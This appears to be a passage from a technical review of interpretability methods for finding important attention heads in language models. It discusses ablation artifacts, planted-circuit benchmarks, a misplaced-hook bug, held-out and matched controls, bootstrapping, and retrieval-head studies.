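Removal curves also may not fall steadily. When Li and colleagues added one more head to a set, their combined score for removal and recovery went down in 17% to 31% of the steps, depending on the order of the symbols in the prompt. Some of the added heads may have worked against the rest of the set, while others may have pushed the effect past its target, which the score penalises.

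Single contributions can still be useful when heads interact. For 500 sets of heads in each ordering, Li and colleagues compared the sum of the heads' direct contributions with the effect of removing the set. The correlation was between 0.84 and 0.92. The sums were therefore a good guide to which sets mattered more, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee that they matched the effects in size.

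## Checks against known circuits, matched controls and fresh data

When two scoring methods disagree about a model, researchers need an outside standard to tell which one is wrong. They can plant a circuit in a model so that they know the right answer, score the chosen heads again on new prompts, or compare those heads with control heads and control tasks.

### Models with a planted circuit

A transformer compiled from a short program, like the one Miller and colleagues tested, has an exactly known circuit. But compiled transformers look little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small, more realistic transformers to carry out known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

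For the compiled programs, Gupta and colleagues first assign each step of the program to a head or MLP block in the new network. They then run the program on one input, but replace one step's value with its value from a second input. They do the same in the network by copying the output of the assigned component, and the training penalises any difference between the two results. An earlier version of this training used only this penalty, so components outside the circuit could still have large effects on the output even when the assigned components behaved exactly as planned. Gupta and colleagues therefore also copy the outputs of unassigned components from one input to another, and penalise the network if its answer changes.

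They used 16 of these models to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections when exactly patching them hardly changes the output, clearly beat a method that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Integrated gradients was a strong competitor to ACDC, but plain attribution patching performed poorly. This is good evidence that the linear approximation causes real mistakes, because the correct circuit wasn't found by running another scoring method on a natural model.

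The replacement value determines whether heads outside the circuit receive credit. The training makes the answer insensitive to swapping such a head's output between inputs, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the head can still contribute a constant. In the squared scores from the linear example, b is the constant part of a head's effect and σ is the standard deviation of the varying part. Suppose the only head in the circuit has b = 0 and σ = 3, and one head outside it has b = 6 and σ = 0. Mean and resample ablation give the first head all the credit. Zero ablation gives it 9 and the outside head 36, or 80% of the total. If there are instead four outside heads with b = 3 and σ = 0, zero ablation gives all five heads a score of 9, so the scores are no longer concentrated in one head.

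This doesn't prove that zero ablation is wrong, because the planted circuit was defined using resampling. Deleting the constant could still break the network. We can use these models to identify which heads process information that varies between inputs, but not which heads the network could function without.

These models are also easier to score than natural ones because their training discourages the self-repair that complicates scores in GPT-2 small. The training penalises the network if a backup head restores the original answer after a swap that should change it. A method that works on these models could therefore still miss a redundant head in other models.

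We also know which heads belong to a planted circuit, but not how much each one should score. A direct test of concentration would measure the share of the total score that each method gives to heads outside the circuit, which should be close to zero. Researchers could run this test because the models and their circuit labels are public. The indirect object model is less suitable because each step of its circuit corresponds to a whole layer of four heads.

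### A hook in the wrong place

Some artifacts come from a programming mistake. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found one in existing code for zero ablation in GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a vector of 64 numbers, z. The layer joins these vectors and multiplies them by one large matrix, which is the same as giving each head its own matrix W and adding the results:

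attention output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

To remove head 3, the code should set z₃ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers in the final sum. Every head contributes to those numbers, so the code removed part of the output of all 12 heads and labelled it as one head.

On a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt, the correlation between the faulty and correct scores was only 0.057. The two top-five lists shared no heads, as we would expect from unrelated rankings, since two random lists of five from 144 heads share none about 84% of the time. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

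The mistake can make effects look either less or more concentrated than they are. If one head has all the effect in its layer and spreads it evenly over the 768 numbers, each of the 12 faulty scores contains about a twelfth of it, so the scores no longer show the concentration. If later layers depend heavily on a few of those numbers, whichever slice contains them will look like a dominant head. Huang's code now includes a test that the intervention zeroes exactly one head's vector and leaves the others unchanged. Such a test rules out this artifact completely, which few of the other checks in this section can do.

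### Held-out prompts and matched heads

Huang's copying prompts have the form "w1 w2 w3 w4 . w1 w2 w3", where each w is a random common word and the correct next word is w4. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of them right. For comparison, Huang used simple addition prompts of the form "Q: a+b=", on which the model scores 0%.

Accuracy can't be used to score heads on the additions, because it is already zero and removing a head can't lower it. If every head scores zero, the top share is undefined. On the copying task, accuracy can detect severe damage but misses smaller effects. The average log-probability of the right word is −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. If removing a head lowers the log-probability by 0.4, the probability falls to about 29%, and the right word may still rank first. Huang therefore scored heads by log-probability, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

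Huang split 200 copying prompts into two halves, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and measured their effects on the second. The table compares their average single-head effect with that of 1,000 random draws of five heads. The layer-matched draws replace each chosen head with an unchosen head from the same layer.

| Comparison | Chosen heads | Control heads | p | What the comparison tests |
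|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, against random heads | 0.412 | 0.029 | 0.001 | Whether any five heads would do as much damage |
| Copying, against layer-matched heads | 0.412 | 0.051 | 0.001 | Whether the damage is typical of those layers |
| Copying effect minus addition effect, against random heads | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.078 | Whether the damage is specific to copying |

The effects were measured on new prompts, so chance errors in the first half can't explain them. The first two comparisons also rule out that removing any head, or any head in those layers, would have had the same effect.

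These figures give a rough estimate of concentration. The random draws average 0.029 nats per head, so the effects of all 144 heads add up to about 4.2 nats. The five chosen heads contribute 5 × 0.412 = 2.06 nats, or about half, compared with 3.5% if every head had the same effect. Their share of the summed absolute effects must be lower, because some heads have negative effects that reduce the 4.2-nat total. The same calculation for DistilGPT2 gives 51%. The scores on new prompts are clearly concentrated in both models.

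The third comparison is much less favourable. Removing one of the chosen heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273 nats on average (0.412 minus 0.139), so about two-thirds of the damage also appeared on a task that the model can't do. Huang had committed in advance to one larger rerun with 500 prompts per task. In that rerun, the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

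In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the five chosen heads had an average effect of 0.586 nats on copying and only about 0.094 on addition, and the difference was well above that of random heads (p = 0.001). The heads in that model seem more specific to copying, although a single control task can't show that they would have little effect on other text.

### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

Huang's ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This excludes sampling noise as the main source of the ranking, but not a systematic artifact of zero ablation. We can write a head's two scores as

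first half: information + constant + noise 1

second half: information + constant + noise 2

"Information" and "constant" are the effects of losing the varying and constant parts of the head's output. Only the noise differs between the halves. If the three parts vary independently across heads, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

(V information + V constant) / (V information + V constant + V noise)

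where each V is a variance across heads. Treating the rank correlation as an ordinary one, 0.974 means that noise accounts for about 2.6% of the variance. The other 97.4% could come entirely from information, entirely from constants, or from any mixture. A head that always adds 100 to the residual stream would keep its high rank on any number of new prompts.

The random and layer-matched controls don't solve this problem. Zeroing a control head also deletes its constant, but Huang chose the five heads because removing them did the most damage, so they may simply be the heads with the most important constants. A tighter control would use heads whose average outputs are about as large as those of the chosen five.

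Some signs suggest that constants matter here. Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers, where a missing constant would affect everything that follows, and removing them also harms addition. The five don't include head 5.5, an induction head from the indirect object circuit, even though the task calls for induction. But early heads can have a real role in detecting repeated words, and backup heads could hide an induction head's effect, so none of these signs is conclusive.

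Mean ablation, with a separate average for each position, would be a much better test because it keeps the constant part. If the same five heads still had half of the total, constants couldn't explain their share. Huang acknowledges that mean and resample ablation would be natural checks, but didn't run them. The original analysis took about 200 seconds on an ordinary processor, so these checks would take little time.

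### Fresh samples of prompts

*Bootstrapping* gives many comparisons instead of the one from a single split. It draws new datasets of the same size from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeats the whole analysis on each. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* uses 100 such datasets per test to study gradient-based circuit discovery in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

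It also calculates the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each indirect object prompt, without gradients. These effects vary widely from prompt to prompt, so the instability doesn't come only from the linear approximation. Gradient estimates add more noise, and the final step of keeping the highest-scoring connections can turn small changes in score into large changes in the circuit.

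This can be consistent with Huang's stable ranking, because a head's effect can vary a lot between prompts while its average stays steady. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1. Huang also ranked 144 heads, whereas GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections, many of them presumably close to any cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.100, a connection that scores 0.101 on one sample and 0.099 on the next drops out of the circuit.

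To measure concentration, it is therefore better to bootstrap the top share than the list of heads above a cutoff. A top share that stays between 35% and 45% across samples is stable even if the minor heads change rank. But the bootstrap can't replace held-out prompts. If a few prompts happen to inflate the leading head's score, the resampled datasets will usually contain those prompts too. The bootstrap also can't reveal a distortion that affects every prompt in the same way, such as a misplaced hook.

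### Circuits for other tasks

Comparing circuits across tasks can reveal whether a method selects the same components whatever the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using integrated gradients and relevance patching. For each of 1,000 examples, they kept the top 10% of components, counting heads and MLP blocks together. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of those lists.

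They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same task, two different estimators | 0.23 |
| Two different tasks, both with integrated gradients | 0.56 |

The choice of estimator therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The estimators differ both in how they pass credit backwards and in where they are calculated. Li and Subramani calculated relevance patching at the corrupted prompt, as in denoising, while integrated gradients averages over points between the two prompts. The 0.23 reflects both differences.

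The high overlap between tasks is weak evidence about attention heads. Gemma-2-2B is the clearest example, with 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and with integrated gradients nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Two lists that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 22, so the shared part is at least about 85% of the combined list, however different the tasks are. In the two Gemma models, the shared part averaged 83% and 88% of the combined circuits, close to what this calculation predicts.

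Heads overlapped much less in Llama-3.2-3B. Each of its six circuits contained roughly 30 to 45 heads, but only three heads appeared in all six, along with 14 MLP blocks. One of the three sends most of its attention to the start-of-text token, which suggests a general role. Ranking heads separately from MLP blocks would show how much of the overlap between tasks comes from heads.

Li and Subramani also tested how specific circuits were to their tasks. They zeroed each task's circuit, measured how much accuracy the task lost, and subtracted the average loss from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for integrated gradients and 5.4 for relevance patching. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. Components in only one of two circuits were usually no more specific. The exception was addition, where removing them reduced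 accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

They repeated the removals with mean ablation, using each component's average over the task's corrupted prompts. The accuracy losses correlated at 0.97 with the original ones, and the differences between own and other circuits became 1.6 and 6.9 points. Constants therefore don't explain the lack of specificity. But the rerun used the same circuits, so it tests the removal step and not the scores that selected the components.

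The agreement may also reflect how much they removed. A model that loses 24 of its 26 MLP blocks will probably fail at every task, whatever values replace the blocks' outputs. Accuracy is then at its floor whichever circuit is removed, so both the specificity difference and the gap between zero and mean ablation shrink towards zero. Removing only the heads and measuring log-probability would be more informative.

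The same problem affects their matched control, a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn from outside it. Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so a full match is impossible. The control is more useful in models where the circuit contains a smaller share of the heads and MLP blocks.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used a stricter test on heads alone. It zeroed heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the change in log-probability on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates, times and facts. A head's selectivity was its damage to one kind of prompt minus its largest damage to any other kind. The top-five set was cleanly selective in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type.

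These results are some evidence for real specialisation. A head's constant output is likely to be similar across short prompts, so removing it should tend to harm performance on many of them, unless later layers use that output for only one task. Concentration also varied under the same method, which would be unexpected if zero ablation always created a dominant head. One head dominated arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, while digit problems in Llama-3-8B depended on all five chosen heads together.

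Even when removing heads harms one task much more than others, that doesn't show what each head does. In Qwen, removing the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 1.875 nats on time arithmetic and by at most 0.486 on other prompts. Quirke then copied the leading head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but copying from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

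### The strongest case for real concentration

Gema and colleagues combined several of these controls in their study of retrieval heads, published in July 2026. They hid a short statement in a context of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asked a question that the model could answer only by understanding the statement, not by copying a matching phrase. For each position j in the context, they calculated

φ(j) = attention to j × (what the head writes from j · direction of the right answer)

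A head's score is the sum of φ over the hidden statement, minus the sum over the rest of the context scaled down to the same length. In an illustrative example, the 12 tokens of the statement contribute 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is about 4.5. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position would score zero, because the two sums would cancel.

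The scores were checked by removing the top 50 heads and testing the models on 800 separate trials. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the right answer.

| Heads removed | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 | 0.321 |
| Top 50 | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by an earlier attention-based score | 0.292 |
| Random heads, across all set sizes | 0.358–0.402 |

In five of the six models, removing the 50 highest-scoring heads brought the retrieval score close to zero. Factual recall and simple arithmetic stayed near their normal levels. Removing the 50 lowest-scoring heads affected neither retrieval nor these other abilities. Removing the highest-scoring heads also hurt performance on tasks that were not used to select them. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs fell from 0.55 to 0.08.

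The method of removal makes this result more convincing. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query, which determines where the head attends, with its average query. The head still writes to the residual stream but can no longer select its source by content, so the damage is much less likely to come from deleting a constant. It is unclear which replacement they used, because the main text and one appendix describe the average query, while an appendix on the implementation describes zeroed queries.

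The separate trials rule out luck in choosing the heads, and the random sets show that removing 50 random heads doesn't break the model. The recall and arithmetic tests make general damage unlikely, but their prompts are short. The chosen heads could be needed for long contexts in general, so a long-context task without retrieval would be a better control.

The random sets also aren't matched by layer. The highest-scoring groups of heads in Qwen3-8B all lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36, so adding Huang's layer-matched control would be useful.

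Removing the bottom-ranked heads is a control for a different problem. The score measures how strongly a head pushes towards the right answer, so removing high-scoring heads might lower that answer's logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues argue that the bottom heads push towards the answer just as strongly, but from elsewhere in the context, and that removing them does no harm. The idea is good, but a negative score can also come from a head that pushes *against* the answer when it reads the statement. The scores are also heavily skewed to the right, which suggests that the bottom heads' scores may be smaller in magnitude than the top heads'. Choosing control heads with the same total push towards the answer would make the comparison cleaner.

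Together, the tests make it very likely that retrieval in these models depends on a small fraction of the heads, but they don't show how much each of those heads contributes. If removing fifty heads together destroys retrieval, one of them could account for most of the effect, or each could contribute a little. When Gema and colleagues scored single heads by activation patching, the top ten shared only two heads with the top ten from their own method in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore interpret the top-ranked heads as a group that matters collectively.
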